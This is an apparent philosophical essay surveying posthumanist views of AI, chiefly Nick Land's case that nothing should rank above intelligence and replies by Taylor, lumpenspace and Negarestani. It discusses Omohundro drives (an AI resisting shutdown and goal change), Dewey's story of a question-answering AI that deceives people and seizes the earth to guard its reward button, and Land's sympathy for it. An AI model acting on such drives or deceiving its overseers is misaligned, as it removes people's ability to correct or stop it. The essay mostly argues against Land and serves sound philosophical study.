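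Roden later doubted parts of his theory. A hyperplastic agent would have no fixed form to preserve, so even the idea that agents maintain themselves might not apply to all of them. He accepts that we may then have no principled way to tell when a disconnection has happened. This further weakens his case for creating posthumans, because we won't know when to start judging them if we can't tell when they have arrived.

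### Hayles on cognition without consciousness

Machines can also make humans less central to thought without leaving wide humanity. Like Bakker, the American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles thinks that most of what the brain does never reaches awareness. In *Unthought* (2017), she counts this hidden work as cognition, including the processes that guide a fork to the mouth. Daniel Punday, in Electronic Book Review's *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities* (2018), quotes her definition of cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". Hayles thinks interpreting involves choosing between alternatives, but not free will. By her definition, a tree has cognition because it moves its leaves to catch more sunlight, but a glacier doesn't, because it can't choose a sunny plain over a shady valley.

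Hayles thinks many machines are capable of cognition too, and that they often share the work with people. A combat drone keeps itself level while a pilot steers it and commanders and lawyers decide what it may attack. She calls such a combination a cognitive assemblage. In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell within milliseconds, too fast for any person to follow, and Hayles doubts that regulation could solve the problems this causes. Punday finds her too pessimistic and points out that two American presidential candidates proposed a tax on such trading in 2016. People can limit the amount of trading without being able to follow each trade.

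Hayles sometimes stretches the idea of cognition too far. In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, Hayles (2019) discusses a program that writes poems by putting randomly chosen words into set places in a line. She says that it has beliefs, such as that the screen will respond to its commands. But the program would send the same commands to a broken screen and learn nothing from the result. Her more recent account, summarised in unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 649*, is stricter and requires a cognitive system to sense, interpret, respond flexibly, anticipate and learn. The poetry program seems to fail this test, but Hayles thinks that large language models, plants and bacteria pass it.

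If Hayles is right, AI can have cognition without being conscious. But cognition in her sense isn't enough to make something the subject of thought, since bacteria have it too. She also doesn't want machines to take over. In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), she blames the belief in human superiority for much of the damage to the planet, but says that only humans can act on a global scale to prevent a collapse. She thinks people and computers now depend on each other like two species in symbiosis. If every computer failed tomorrow, she writes in the 2019 essay, perhaps most of humanity would die. Still, in Damiani's interview *When We Became Posthuman* (2025), she compares dealing with language models to communicating with aliens, because they use our words but have never drawn breath to say them.

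### Bratton on computation and the planet

Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, argues that computers matter most for what they allow people to discover. In *Planetary Sapience*, Bratton (2021) imagines a film of the earth's history played very fast. After billions of years of volcanoes and drifting continents, satellites and cables suddenly surround the planet in the last few moments. He calls this network planetary-scale computation and describes it as an "epistemological technology", a term he takes from the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. Such technologies have their greatest effect by revealing how the world works. By revealing microbes, for example, microscopes permanently changed how people think of a clean table.

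Bratton's main example is climate change, which he says we know about because of planetary-scale computation. That is a little too strong, since the British engineer Guy Callendar calculated by hand in 1938, from weather-station records, that the world had been warming. Computers and satellites have since made this knowledge far more detailed and secure. Noema reports a different objection from the anthropologist Tobias Rees, who thinks our technologies helped to create the planetary condition Bratton describes, rather than just revealing it. Rees may be right about the idea of the planet as a single connected system, but the rise in temperature did not depend on anyone having that idea.

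Bratton hopes that human and machine intelligence will together achieve what neither could alone. His example is the 2016 match between Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. AlphaGo played a move that experts said no human would have thought of, and Lee later played a brilliant, unexpected move of his own. Bratton thinks the program had helped Lee see the game differently. AlphaGo still won the match four games to one, so a machine can teach a person something and remain the stronger player.

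Bratton wants to use planetary-scale computation to repair the earth's climate and ecosystems, and he says its value depends on the purposes "to which we put it". In his account, machines may supply much of the knowledge, but people still decide what it is for. He also asks, without answering, whether the growth of intelligence in animals, humans or machines is a fundamental purpose of life. If it is, it may not matter much which of them does the thinking.

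## Land's second argument: nothing should rank above intelligence

Bratton left open whether the growth of intelligence is a fundamental purpose of life. Nick Land had already answered yes on Xenosystems, a blog he started in 2013. There he argues with people who study the dangers of AI, and his main claim is that no mind can consistently rank anything above intelligence. If he is right, the four-step argument gains a reason it lacked for thinking that understanding matters more than human leadership or survival. In *Book review*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2024), considers the blog a better introduction to Land than *Fanged Noumena*.

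### Intelligence and paperclips

A final goal is something a mind wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else, as most people want money. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis were intelligence and the other final goals, there could be a mind at nearly every point.

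Bostrom's best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns all the matter it can reach, including people, into paperclips. It may understand that its designers only wanted enough for an office, but understanding this doesn't change its goal.

In the lecture course *Anthropol*, Land (2015) traced this idea to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote that reason "is and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Hume thought beliefs alone never move anyone to act. The belief that it is raining makes people take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry.

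The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is only that very intelligent minds with strange goals could exist. The strong form adds that they would be no harder to make than other minds of equal intelligence, unless the goal itself is hard to pursue. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips, so a mind that wanted them for their own sake shouldn't need a special kind of intelligence either. This is convincing about how such a mind would plan, but it doesn't show whether the mind would still want paperclips after rebuilding itself many times.

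In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro pointed out that minds with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones, now known as Omohundro drives. A machine built to make paperclips can't make them if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to protect itself. It also has reasons to acquire energy and steel, to use them efficiently and to become more intelligent. And it has a reason to keep its final goal as it is, because if it came to prefer staples it would make fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses to take it because he doesn't want people to die.

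Bostrom also accepts that these drives exist. Because of them, two minds may behave alike for a long time even if one ultimately wants to make paperclips and the other wants to cure diseases.

### Means that become ends

In his 2013 post "Against Orthogonality", Land claims that Omohundro drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", meaning that there are no real purposes beyond them. The blogger Pollack reproduces the post's main passage in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Land's reason is historical: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. For example, a liking for sweet things helped our ancestors find ripe fruit, but people now enjoy sweetness for its own sake and even buy sweeteners that contain no energy.

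Pollack finds the history plausible but thinks Land can't know that there are no purposes outside nature. He adds that if there are none, people are free to choose their own, and he might choose the health and happiness of human societies. This second reply applies even if Land is right about nature, because nature doesn't oblige us to care about intelligence any more than it obliges us to care about happiness.

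The history of our values also gives Land's argument too little support. Parental love probably evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes. But people also love adopted children, and that love is just as real even though it doesn't help them pass on their genes. Something that began as a means can become an end in itself, so the drives explain where our purposes came from, but they aren't the only purposes we have.

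Almost any means can become an end in this way. A miser first wants money for what it buys, then comes to want it for its own sake. A machine rewarded for making paperclips might likewise come to want paperclips for their own sake. Land's account of how values arise therefore also explains how a paperclip maximiser might arise.

In "Monkey Business" (2013), Land applies the same idea to the economy. People set up markets to meet their needs, and then growth becomes a goal in its own right. Traditional conservatives want the economy to serve something higher, but Land welcomes the reversal and calls resistance to it "advocacy for the perpetuation of stupidity". The philosopher Reza Negarestani replies in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) that practical reason is compatible with efficiency but includes deciding what the efficiency is for. A hospital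 manager who wants shorter waiting times can still object if staff achieve them by discharging patients too early.

Land also argues that a superintelligent mind couldn't stay attached to a stupid goal. In "Stupid Monsters" (2014), he says that a mind becomes highly intelligent only by working on itself, so it will examine what it wants as well as how to get it. His evidence is that evolution failed to keep human minds devoted to reproduction, and that Moses had little more success controlling them with commandments. He adds that large brains appeared very late in the history of life, which suggests to him that a powerful mind is hard to enslave to a fixed purpose. A simpler explanation for that delay is that large brains need a lot of energy, with the human one using about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and most animals do well without one.

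Evolution's failure to make reproduction the main goal of human beings is better evidence. Yudkowsky also uses it, as a reason to expect that people will struggle to give an AI the goals they intend. But it shows only that goals drift, and Land's argument requires them to drift towards intelligence. Humans now use contraception, write string quartets and support football clubs, and few have made the growth of intelligence their main aim.

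### Winning and being right

Land next claims that a mind that improves itself will outcompete one that doesn't. In his lectures he called the paperclip maximiser a strange model of runaway intelligence, because making paperclips doesn't make the machine more intelligent. A rival whose only goal was to improve itself would put no effort into making them.

But a paperclip maximiser also has good reason to improve itself. It could spend its first thousand years growing more intelligent and defeating its rivals, then start making paperclips once it was safe. During the competition, the two machines would behave in much the same way. To show that the self-improver would win, Land has to show that the goal of making paperclips is a disadvantage even before the machine makes any.

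In Triple Ampersand, Negarestani objects that outcompeting a rival is not a justification. Land forecasts which minds will prevail, but it doesn't follow that they should. Bindweed outcompetes roses in many gardens, but that doesn't give gardeners a reason to plant it. The same objection applies to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who also argues from competition.

Negarestani also distinguishes being selected from being selected for. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference with a child's toy that sorts balls through holes of different sizes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of them happen to be green. The toy has selected green balls, but it selected them for being small. Similarly, the most intelligent AI systems may outlast the others because their owners had the most money, which paid for both the intelligence and the survival. To say that competition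 selects for intelligence, Land must explain how it does so and what would have happened to an equally well-funded but less intelligent system.

He could partly explain this, because intelligence helps with so many tasks that it must often contribute to success. The objection therefore damages his view of history more than his forecast. Even if competition selects for intelligence, intelligence is not its purpose, just as the toy has no goal of getting small balls.

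### Gandhi's second pill

"Will-to-Think" (2014) contains a better argument, because it doesn't depend on who wins. Land thinks Yudkowsky made it too easy for Gandhi to refuse the pill, because Gandhi knew exactly what it would do. He imagines a second pill that would greatly increase Gandhi's intelligence and might also change his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi can't predict how, because he couldn't follow the reasoning that leads to the change until he had taken the pill.

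Land calls the desire to take the pill the "will to think". He describes the choice as a "Boolean dilemma", meaning that there are only two options, and reduces it to whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. Gandhi must either take the pill or answer yes, and Land claims that answering yes is "self-destructively contradictory".

Land says little about where the contradiction lies, except that anyone who agrees to think about the question has already decided it. He seems to mean that Gandhi needs his intelligence to work out whether to refuse. If Gandhi trusts his reasoning enough to act on it, he ought to want better reasoning, and if he refuses without thinking, he has no reason for refusing.

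But this argument uses "intelligence" to mean both the reasoning a person uses to make a decision and the capability of the mind they are deciding about. Gandhi must use his own reasoning to decide whether to take the pill, but this doesn't commit him to trusting whatever more capable mind results. Parents also have to use their intelligence to choose a babysitter, but they don't have to choose the most intelligent applicant. If one of the applicants is a thief, intelligence makes that applicant a worse choice. A more capable mind achieves more of what it wants, so its values matter more.

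Land could reply that Gandhi's present values might be mistaken, and that a better thinker would be more likely to notice. This is a serious point, because people have given up cruel beliefs after thinking about them. A student who goes to university can't foresee what she will care about when she leaves, but we would think less of her if she stayed at home to protect her opinions.

The reply assumes that values can be mistaken in the way beliefs about the weather can. If there are moral facts, a more intelligent Gandhi might discover them, though he would have to care about what he discovered. If there are none, the pill may just replace one set of values with another. Gandhi also cannot tell beforehand whether his values would change because he had found a flaw in them or because the pill had damaged his conscience. The student is better placed because her opinions will change gradually,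 she can leave, and she can ask earlier students what happened to them.

One reader of Taylor's review objected that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to overturn his values. He could first try to understand what preserving his values would mean, or find out which ways of thinking tend to give correct answers in philosophy. All of these involve thinking harder, so Gandhi can have the will to think and still refuse the pill.

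Taylor, who says she would be inclined to take the pill, answered that it was never realistic. To her, the important point is that in practice thinking makes people more intelligent and changes their values in the process. The reader pointed out that some people think about the basis of ethics, conclude that there are no moral facts, and keep the values they had. Another reader defended Land by saying that we should consider ourselves lucky our early ancestors didn't hold back. We are lucky, but this can't show that they would have been wrong to hold back, since almost any successor, including a paperclip maximiser, would approve of the changes that produced it.

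The pill also differs from AI in that it makes Gandhi himself more intelligent, whereas someone who builds a superior machine stays as intelligent as before. The will to think could justify going to university, inventing better notation, or even having surgery on one's own brain, but it doesn't by itself justify leaving the thinking to a machine.

### Pythia

Land tries to close this gap with Pythia, his name for a superior artificial mind, after the priestess who spoke for the oracle at Delphi. In "Pythia Unbound", Land discusses a story told by Daniel Dewey, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, about a machine that only answers questions and gets its reward when someone presses a button. Its advice is so good that people come to depend on it. It tricks them into making tiny machines that it can control, then converts much of the earth into protection for its button and begins to worry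 about the eventual expansion of the sun. Dewey tells the story as a warning, but Land sides with Pythia. His other posts imply that a mind that intelligent would soon lose interest in a button.

At the end of "Will-to-Think", Land argues that whatever we consistently want "leads through Pythia", and concludes that Pythia is what we really want. By this reasoning, people who want to end disease or travel to the stars really want greater intelligence, because they will need it to achieve those goals.

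Negarestani answers in Triple Ampersand that needing oxygen to write doesn't mean he really wants oxygen instead of writing. He thinks Land uses "want" first for a goal, then for a step needed to reach it, and then for a goal again. He also discusses Land's appeal to the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who argued that roundabout methods of production can yield more than direct ones. Someone who spends a week making a net may catch more fish than someone who starts at once with bare hands, but the purpose of the net is still to catch fish, however long it took to make.

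The premise is doubtful too. A woman who wants to spend an evening with her brother doesn't need a superintelligence. By "consistently", Land may mean that if she pursues the wish far enough, she will want her brother to stay healthy, then better medicine, and eventually better minds to discover it. But she wants the medicine for her brother. A Pythia that cured every disease and had no further use for people would be no good to her. If she needs a Pythia at all, she needs one that cares about what she cares about, and building an AI to do that is the kind of control Land opposes.

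### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Land describes his own position as a diagonal, a line along which goals change together with intelligence. Taylor has proposed an "obliqueness thesis", which falls between Bostrom's right angle and Land's diagonal. She thinks goals tend to change as minds become more intelligent, but don't all end up the same.

One of her arguments concerns consistency. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. If they have a cup of coffee, a trader can charge them a penny to swap it for tea, another to swap the tea for cocoa, and a third to swap the cocoa for coffee, leaving them three pence poorer with the drink they started with. A more intelligent person would notice this and change their preferences. So intelligence does affect what minds want, contrary to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. But consistency alone doesn't determine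 whether tea or cocoa should come first, so it doesn't lead every mind to Land's goal.

Taylor also argues that goals depend on a picture of the world. For example, a man whose chief aim is to please the spirit of a river might learn that there is no spirit. He may then devote himself to the river's fish, to his neighbours who believed in the spirit, or to nothing in particular, and his old goal doesn't settle which. Taylor suspects that better physics would leave many goals similarly unsettled, including the paperclip maximiser's. "Paperclip" is an obvious category to a mind about as intelligent as ours, but it may be an awkward one for a mind that thinks in terms of particles and fields.

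The river spirit is a stronger example than the paperclip. The spirit turned out not to exist, whereas physicists who know that paperclips are mostly empty space still recognise and buy them. Learning what something is made of doesn't usually show that it is unreal. But Taylor's thesis needs only some goals to change in this way, and it is hard to deny that some would.

Her third argument is that people who think about a question for a long time often come to treat more cases alike. For instance, they may stop caring whether a person keeps the same atoms, because one carbon atom is exactly like another. Yudkowsky's followers could call this a change of belief that leaves the final goal unchanged. Taylor doubts that real minds divide neatly into beliefs that change and values that don't. In humans, at least, the two seem thoroughly mixed, since we acquire our values partly by talking about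 them.

Taylor guesses that values are only three degrees away from Land's diagonal, though she says she isn't sure what question this answers. She compares people who hope to influence the distant future to sailors in a current, who would be foolish to ignore the current or to give up steering.

Another reader objected that if different superintelligences could end up with different values, it matters as much as ever which one people build. Taylor replied that people have less influence than this suggests, because a superintelligence's values would have to change to fit a new picture of the world. But even limited influence can matter greatly. In Taylor's own comparison, a ship that sails from Lisbon to New York three degrees off course will miss it by nearly 300 kilometres. People's influence over a superintelligence's values may be similarly small, but it is worth arguing over if it decides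 whether humanity survives.

### A narrower claim in 2026

In April 2026 a writer who posts as lumpenspace restated Land's argument in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. The essay is more careful than Land's posts, mainly because lumpenspace concedes so much. Lumpenspace accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, that a machine could understand our values perfectly without sharing them, that no moral argument would convince every possible mind, and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist. Lumpenspace denies only that an AI that reflects on itself and keeps improving is likely to stay attached to a simple goal it picked up in training.

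The main argument is that keeping such a goal takes a lot of resources, which would give the paperclip maximiser the disadvantage Land needed. The machine has to learn enough science and strategy to overcome its rivals, while keeping a clear idea of a paperclip as its picture of the world changes. It has to go on treating paperclips as the point of everything even after discovering that it wants them only because of an accident in its training. It must reject changes to itself that would make it more capable but less devoted to paperclips. It also has to defend itself against rivals that pursue power directly and face none of these demands. Lumpenspace thinks these demands could decide the result of a long and ruthless competition.

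Some of them look very small. A machine that can redesign itself could store a description of a paperclip and consult it when necessary. Lumpenspace also concedes that the machine could postpone making paperclips and concentrate on science for as long as it needed to. A more serious difficulty is that it might struggle to keep its goal unchanged through thousands of redesigns. But a machine devoted to increasing intelligence would have a similar problem, because it must keep some idea of what counts as intelligence while everything else about it changes.

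Lumpenspace replies that intelligence is a special goal because it helps almost everywhere, including in surroundings no ancestor ever met, whereas a claw is useful for fighting or digging. The essay offers human history as weak evidence that intelligence also broadens goals. An alien who saw the Large Hadron Collider, the giant particle accelerator near Geneva, wouldn't guess that its builders evolved to find food and mates. Critics say that such projects are still displays of status, like a peacock's tail. Lumpenspace accepts this and thinks it helps the argument, because an old drive for status has led people to explore physics.

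The example does show that intelligence can take an old drive far from where it started. But people also use the same science to make slot machines and more addictive snacks. Intelligence has given us many more ways to pursue narrow aims as well as broad ones.

Lumpenspace thinks the hardest objection is that a stupid goal only has to win once. The first superintelligence might gain so large a lead that it could prevent any rival from arising, and then competition would no longer select against a goal like making paperclips. Lumpenspace answers that ruling everything forever would itself take enormous intelligence, since the machine would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its own descendants. This is probably true, but it shows only that the machine must stay intelligent, which it could do in order to protect its paperclips. Lumpenspace also finds it hard to believe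 in a creature with "Godlike means, buglike ends", but that isn't an argument against one, and Lumpenspace has already granted that such a creature could exist.

Unlike Land, lumpenspace lists observations that would count against the theory. It would be weakened if AI systems kept to the literal targets of their training as they became more capable and their picture of the world changed, or if systems with rigid, narrow targets regularly beat systems that seek intelligence in complex surroundings. Lumpenspace also admits that if a single ruler fixed a narrow goal early on, the theory would be much less comforting, even if it were true in the long run.

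### Ants and locusts

A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* doubted that competition favours intelligence as much as its author thinks. The commenter argued that ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings, even though they can adapt only through slow biological evolution. Small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources and adopt useful techniques from one another. Huge numbers of fast, varied and fairly simple programs might then outcompete a few highly intelligent ones.

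Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. We could in some places, but people have long tried to get rid of certain ants with little success. Ants also don't need to rule anything to survive. The reply works only if the competition is for control of everything, and the essay needs a reason to expect that.

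Another commenter explained why simple minds might win even that competition. Thinking uses energy, so selection removes any intelligence whose benefits don't outweigh the energy it uses. A sea squirt larva, for example, has a simple brain while it swims, but breaks most of it down after settling on a rock. Greater intelligence has often helped animals in the past by giving them access to new sources of energy. If those sources run out, or if there is little left to invent, the winners may be machines like locusts, with just enough intelligence to spread through space, consume what they find and make copies of themselves.

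Land's defenders answered that intelligence usually brings in more energy than it uses. The most intelligent species on earth already controls most of the planet's resources. Taylor added that a war in space would require several kinds of mind, including very intelligent ones, because numbers are of little use to a side with a bad strategy. This may well be right while there are enemies to outwit, but nobody knows whether it would still be true after one side had won.

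If Land's admirers would be sorry to see locusts take over the universe, they don't believe that whatever wins deserves to win. They must value intelligence for some reason other than its success in competition.

Another reason lumpenspace gives is that a universe without humans needn't be worthless, because other minds might also produce understanding and beauty. That is plausible, and people who care only about human minds should take it seriously. But lumpenspace also expects that a real superintelligence might be "utterly indifferent to whether we survive", and says in the comments that the essay isn't an argument that peaceful coexistence is likely. The possibility of valuable minds after us is a reason not to despair if we disappear, but it would be a reason to let them replace us only if they couldn't exist alongside us and what they added were worth more than everything lost.

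## Negarestani's alternative: a thinker must answer to reasons

Someone who hopes that machine minds will be worth having needs a way to tell a thinker from a thing that merely wins. For Reza Negarestani, a thinker can give reasons for what it claims and changes its mind when those reasons turn out to be bad. Negarestani started out as a follower of Land. *Spirit in the Crypt* (Lê, 2019) recounts that he wrote his first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), under Land's influence. He still thinks that thought may leave its present human form and that a machine could carry it on. But Land expects this change to come from something outside humanity, whereas Negarestani thinks people will bring it about by following their own reasoning wherever it leads. In his view, which he calls rational inhumanism, reason can remake the human beyond recognition but has to stay answerable to criticism.

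### What it takes to have a thought

A parrot can learn to squawk "red" when it sees a red ball, perhaps as reliably as a child. But a child who says that the ball is red also has to accept that it is coloured, and can't add that it is green all over. If someone points out that the lamp in the room is red, she may take her claim back. Negarestani follows Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom in thinking that this is the difference between reacting to the world and thinking about it. Sellars used the term "space of reasons" for the practice of justifying claims and being open to correction.

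The central idea in Negarestani's *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (2014) is commitment. Anyone who makes a claim or a promise takes on a commitment, which brings others with it. A man who agrees to look after his neighbour's dog has also agreed to walk it in the rain, and to find somebody else if he turns out to be allergic. He may not have thought of this when he said yes, but if he refuses to work out what else his promise requires, he hasn't really made one. Negarestani calls creatures that can reason in this way sapient, and those that only feel and respond merely sentient. Both are subject to laws, as a falling stone is, but only sapient creatures can recognise a rule as a rule and ask whether to change it.

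Negarestani argues that if being human means taking part in giving and asking for reasons, people committed to humanity must accept what those reasons imply about them, however unflattering. The French philosopher Michel Foucault had imagined man disappearing like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea, and for Negarestani, reason is the wave that erases the face. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (2014), he admits that later conceptions of the human may keep so few familiar features that people will wonder whether to call them human. *inhumanism reason blackness feminism*, an essay in Glass Bead, similarly warns that the aims of human reason may displace the human.

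On this view, traditional humanists and antihumanists such as Land make the same mistake. Both think of humanity as a finished object with a fixed nature, which humanists revere and antihumanists want to destroy. In *The Inhuman (shortened version)* (2022), a restatement of the essay, Negarestani adds that both tell people what they ought to do. Someone can therefore ask for the reasons behind even the advice to let humanity go.

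### A robot learns to talk

Negarestani argues that reasoning consists of simpler abilities that are not themselves reasoning, much as long division consists of small steps that a child can learn one at a time. Anything that had these abilities and could combine them could therefore reason, whatever its body was like, even if it had no neurons.

His book *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) develops this through a thought experiment about a robot called K, which Lê summarises. K has sensors and a few built-in goals, such as self-preservation. In a scene borrowed from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a fuzzy grey patch comes out from behind a bush, approaches a black slab and makes a noise. K can track the patch and predict where it will go, but it has no concept of a monkey, or of itself.

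Negarestani next gives K a device for making sounds and puts it among robots that can already talk. K learns to connect their sounds with what it senses. Sometimes they contradict it, so K now has to distinguish how things seem to it from how they are, which it didn't need to do when it was alone. It also has to learn to combine sounds so that it can say more than an animal's alarm call, which can warn of a predator but doesn't reveal its kind or exact location. Eventually K can report that the grey thing was over there and is now next to the slab. It can also withdraw a report. If K calls something red and another robot shows that there is blue mixed in, K has to call it purple and give up whatever followed from its being red.

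Being contradicted is a good way to learn that one can be wrong, but it may not be the only way. A solitary robot could walk round the slab, find that it was thinner than it had looked from the front, and make better guesses about slabs afterwards. Negarestani would answer that the robot has only exchanged one impression for another, and that it needs a standard shared with others before it can count the old impression as a mistake. This answer makes shared language essential by setting a strict test for what counts as a mistake, and Land's defenders need not accept that test.

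### A title that a machine could earn

If K can defend and revise its judgements, it has what Negarestani thinks matters about being human. In his 2022 restatement he calls "the human" a transferable right, which could pass to an animal or a machine that took responsibility for its judgements. Those who grant this right must let the new holder do what it thinks is right, even if they built that holder. "Liberate that which liberates itself from you", he writes, because anything else continues slavery. He mentions having unspecified objections to the original essay, but he makes the same argument in Triple Ampersand in December 2025. There he says people would owe such a machine recognition, freedom from domination and a refusal to invent new forms of slavery.

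Negarestani's standard creates a problem for a company that sells access to an AI and advertises it as the greatest thinker of the age. Either the claim is true and the company is selling a person's labour, or the company has oversold a tool.

The idea of an earned title is awkward for humans too, because babies and people in the last stages of dementia can't defend their judgements. Negarestani could say that we owe them care because they can suffer, but then reasoning isn't the only source of moral standing, and a machine that could suffer but not reason would also have a claim on us.

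Recognizing an AI as a thinker would also not entitle it to lead. A new colleague in a university department has a right to speak at meetings, disagree and resign, but not to run the department. The existing staff are also entitled to freedom from domination. So even if an AI met all of Negarestani's conditions, his argument would justify including it among thinkers, but not excluding anyone else.

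### The oracle and the debater

Suppose the salmon have disappeared from a river, and the towns along it consult two AI systems. One, the oracle, tells the towns to demolish an old weir and gives no explanation. The other, the debater, blames warm water from a power station. It explains that salmon need cool water and that the river is four degrees warmer below the station. This commits it to the claim that the decline began after the station opened. An angler objects that his club's records show the catch falling three years before that.

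The debater checks the records and withdraws its advice to close the station. Then it looks for what changed in the earlier year and finds that the owners of the weir had rebuilt it without the channel that let fish swim past. It recommends putting the channel back, which costs much less than demolishing the weir.

The oracle had found the right weir immediately, but the towns couldn't tell that it was right, and without its reasons they couldn't have found the cheaper remedy. If it had been right about the last hundred rivers, they would have been sensible to follow its advice, as sailors follow a barometer, but their reason would have been its record, which people had to collect and check. By Negarestani's standard, the oracle might be very useful, and very powerful in the wrong hands, but it would have no claim to lead anyone's thinking.

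Negarestani goes further in Triple Ampersand, where he says that an intelligence nobody can make intelligible is not intelligence at all. He says he isn't demanding full transparency in advance, only that others can reconstruct and correct what a thinker claims. Requiring thinkers to explain themselves would be too strong, because the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was clearly intelligent, yet he wrote down many formulas without proofs and credited a goddess with some of them. Ramanujan passes Negarestani's test because other mathematicians later proved most of his formulas and found mistakes in a few.

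A chatbot that apologised and changed its answer after every objection would have impressed the angler just as much as the debater did. To find out whether a system responds to reasons, people must also try bad objections on it. If the angler had blamed his brother-in-law's new boat for frightening away every salmon in the river, the debater should not have changed its answer.

The reasons a system gives also don't have to describe what went on inside it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it had carried the one was wrong about how it did the sum, but carrying the one is still a good way to show that the sum was right. Sellars's distinction between causes and reasons allows for this. A debater would fail to answer to reasons if it conceded the angler's point and then kept telling the towns to close the power station.

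### Markets as judges

Negarestani complains that Land treats the market as an oracle. "Price is a signal, not a reason", he writes in Triple Ampersand. After an earthquake, for instance, a bottle of water may sell for twenty pounds. The price shows that water is scarce and that people will pay a lot for it. But it would be the same whether the pipes had burst or one man had bought every bottle in town and posted guards. People need a standard other than price to judge the second situation worse.

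In a passage that Lê quotes, Land answers that anyone who second-guesses the market runs into the "calculation problem", the economic argument that no planner could gather all the scattered knowledge that prices bring together. This is a good argument against central price-setting, but it can hardly show that markets make reasons unnecessary, because it is itself a reason that economists have defended against critics for a century. It also concerns how to supply people with what they will pay for, which includes things that are false, such as horoscopes.

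The other half of the complaint is that Land treats objections as symptoms. If somebody worries that AI will harm people, Land can describe the worry as panicking primates defending themselves instead of answering it. But a frightened person may still be right. If a nervous passenger reports a loose panel on the wing, the crew have to check it, even if she was looking at the wing because she was afraid.

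This is fair to much of Land's writing, though not to the argument about Gandhi's pill, which gives opponents something to answer. Negarestani has the habit himself. In 2014 he accused Marxists of meeting every proposal with a stock question such as "who decides?", and in 2025 he attributed Land's popularity to the left's exhaustion and the right's resentments. Thomas Moynihan, in a 2019 review of *Intelligence and Spirit*, compares believers in self-improving superintelligence to Mr Mystic, a character in an 1817 satirical novel who prefers the obscure to anything the public can inspect. The comparison may be accurate, but it doesn't show that the believers are wrong.

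### Lê's defence of Land

Although *Intelligence and Spirit* never mentions Land, Lê finds ten objections to him in it and argues that all of them fail. Triple Ampersand's *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020) does not treat the book as a point-by-point reply to Land, but Lê's defence doesn't depend on whom Negarestani had in mind.

Lê relies on *Crypto-Current*, a book about bitcoin that Land began posting online in 2018. People can copy a digital file and so spend the same digital coin twice. Banks prevent this by keeping accounts that their customers trust. Bitcoin replaces the bank with the blockchain, a public record of every payment that many computers store. Some of these computers, called miners, compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. The winner adds the next batch of payments to the record and earns new coins. To change an old payment, a cheat would have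 to redo all the work since then faster than the rest of the network, so people can rely on the record without discussing who owns what.

Land writes that bitcoin reaches binding decisions "without a referee". Negarestani had said in 2014 that the game of giving reasons has no referee either, but it doesn't reach binding decisions, because anybody can reopen any question. Negarestani regards this as its great strength, while Land regards it as a defect, because a theory that people may need to revise may be wrong now, and bias and corruption can enter wherever people use their judgement. Lê adds that modern thought has often advanced by replacing judgement with calculation.

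Lê next argues that Negarestani brings humanism back in. Negarestani says he has removed the accidental features of human thought and kept only what any mind must have, which is language and a community to use it in. Lê considers these two more human features. Land can agree that humans think by exchanging reasons, and even that they can change themselves by doing so, without assuming that every intelligence must work this way. Lê's example is connectionism, the approach behind today's neural networks, in which large numbers of simple units adjust the links between them until the whole network behaves capably, without the units exchanging reasons. Negarestani accuses antihumanists of mistaking one local version of the human for the whole, and Lê thinks Negarestani makes the same mistake about intelligence.

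Lê also thinks that Negarestani takes the community of reasoners for granted. In one puzzle, several Byzantine generals must agree on a plan but can communicate only through messengers, some of whom may be traitors. Sending more messages won't help if any of them may be false. Bitcoin avoids this problem by accompanying each message with proof that somebody did a large amount of computation, which the receiver can check without trusting the sender. On this view, people can reason together only after something other than reasoning has given them grounds for trust.

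Finally, Lê argues that discussion is more than shared opinion only when facts constrain it. Two geologists can argue about whether there is oil under a field, but drilling will settle it. He thinks the same is true of his dispute with Negarestani. Minds that fail to cultivate their intelligence will probably die out, whatever arguments they had for their way of life, and "only time will tell" which kind of mind is superior.

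### Can time settle the argument?

Bitcoin is a poor example for Lê's purpose. The blockchain can't distinguish a payment for bread from a ransom, and a thief who steals the owner's password can spend the coins. People have also overruled the blockchain. In August 2010 somebody exploited a programming error to create more than 184 billion bitcoins, although the total is supposed to be limited to 21 million, and the network accepted them. Programmers discussed the problem on an online forum and released corrected software within hours, and enough users adopted it to erase the coins. People knew what bitcoin was for, so they decided that accepting the coins had been a mistake.

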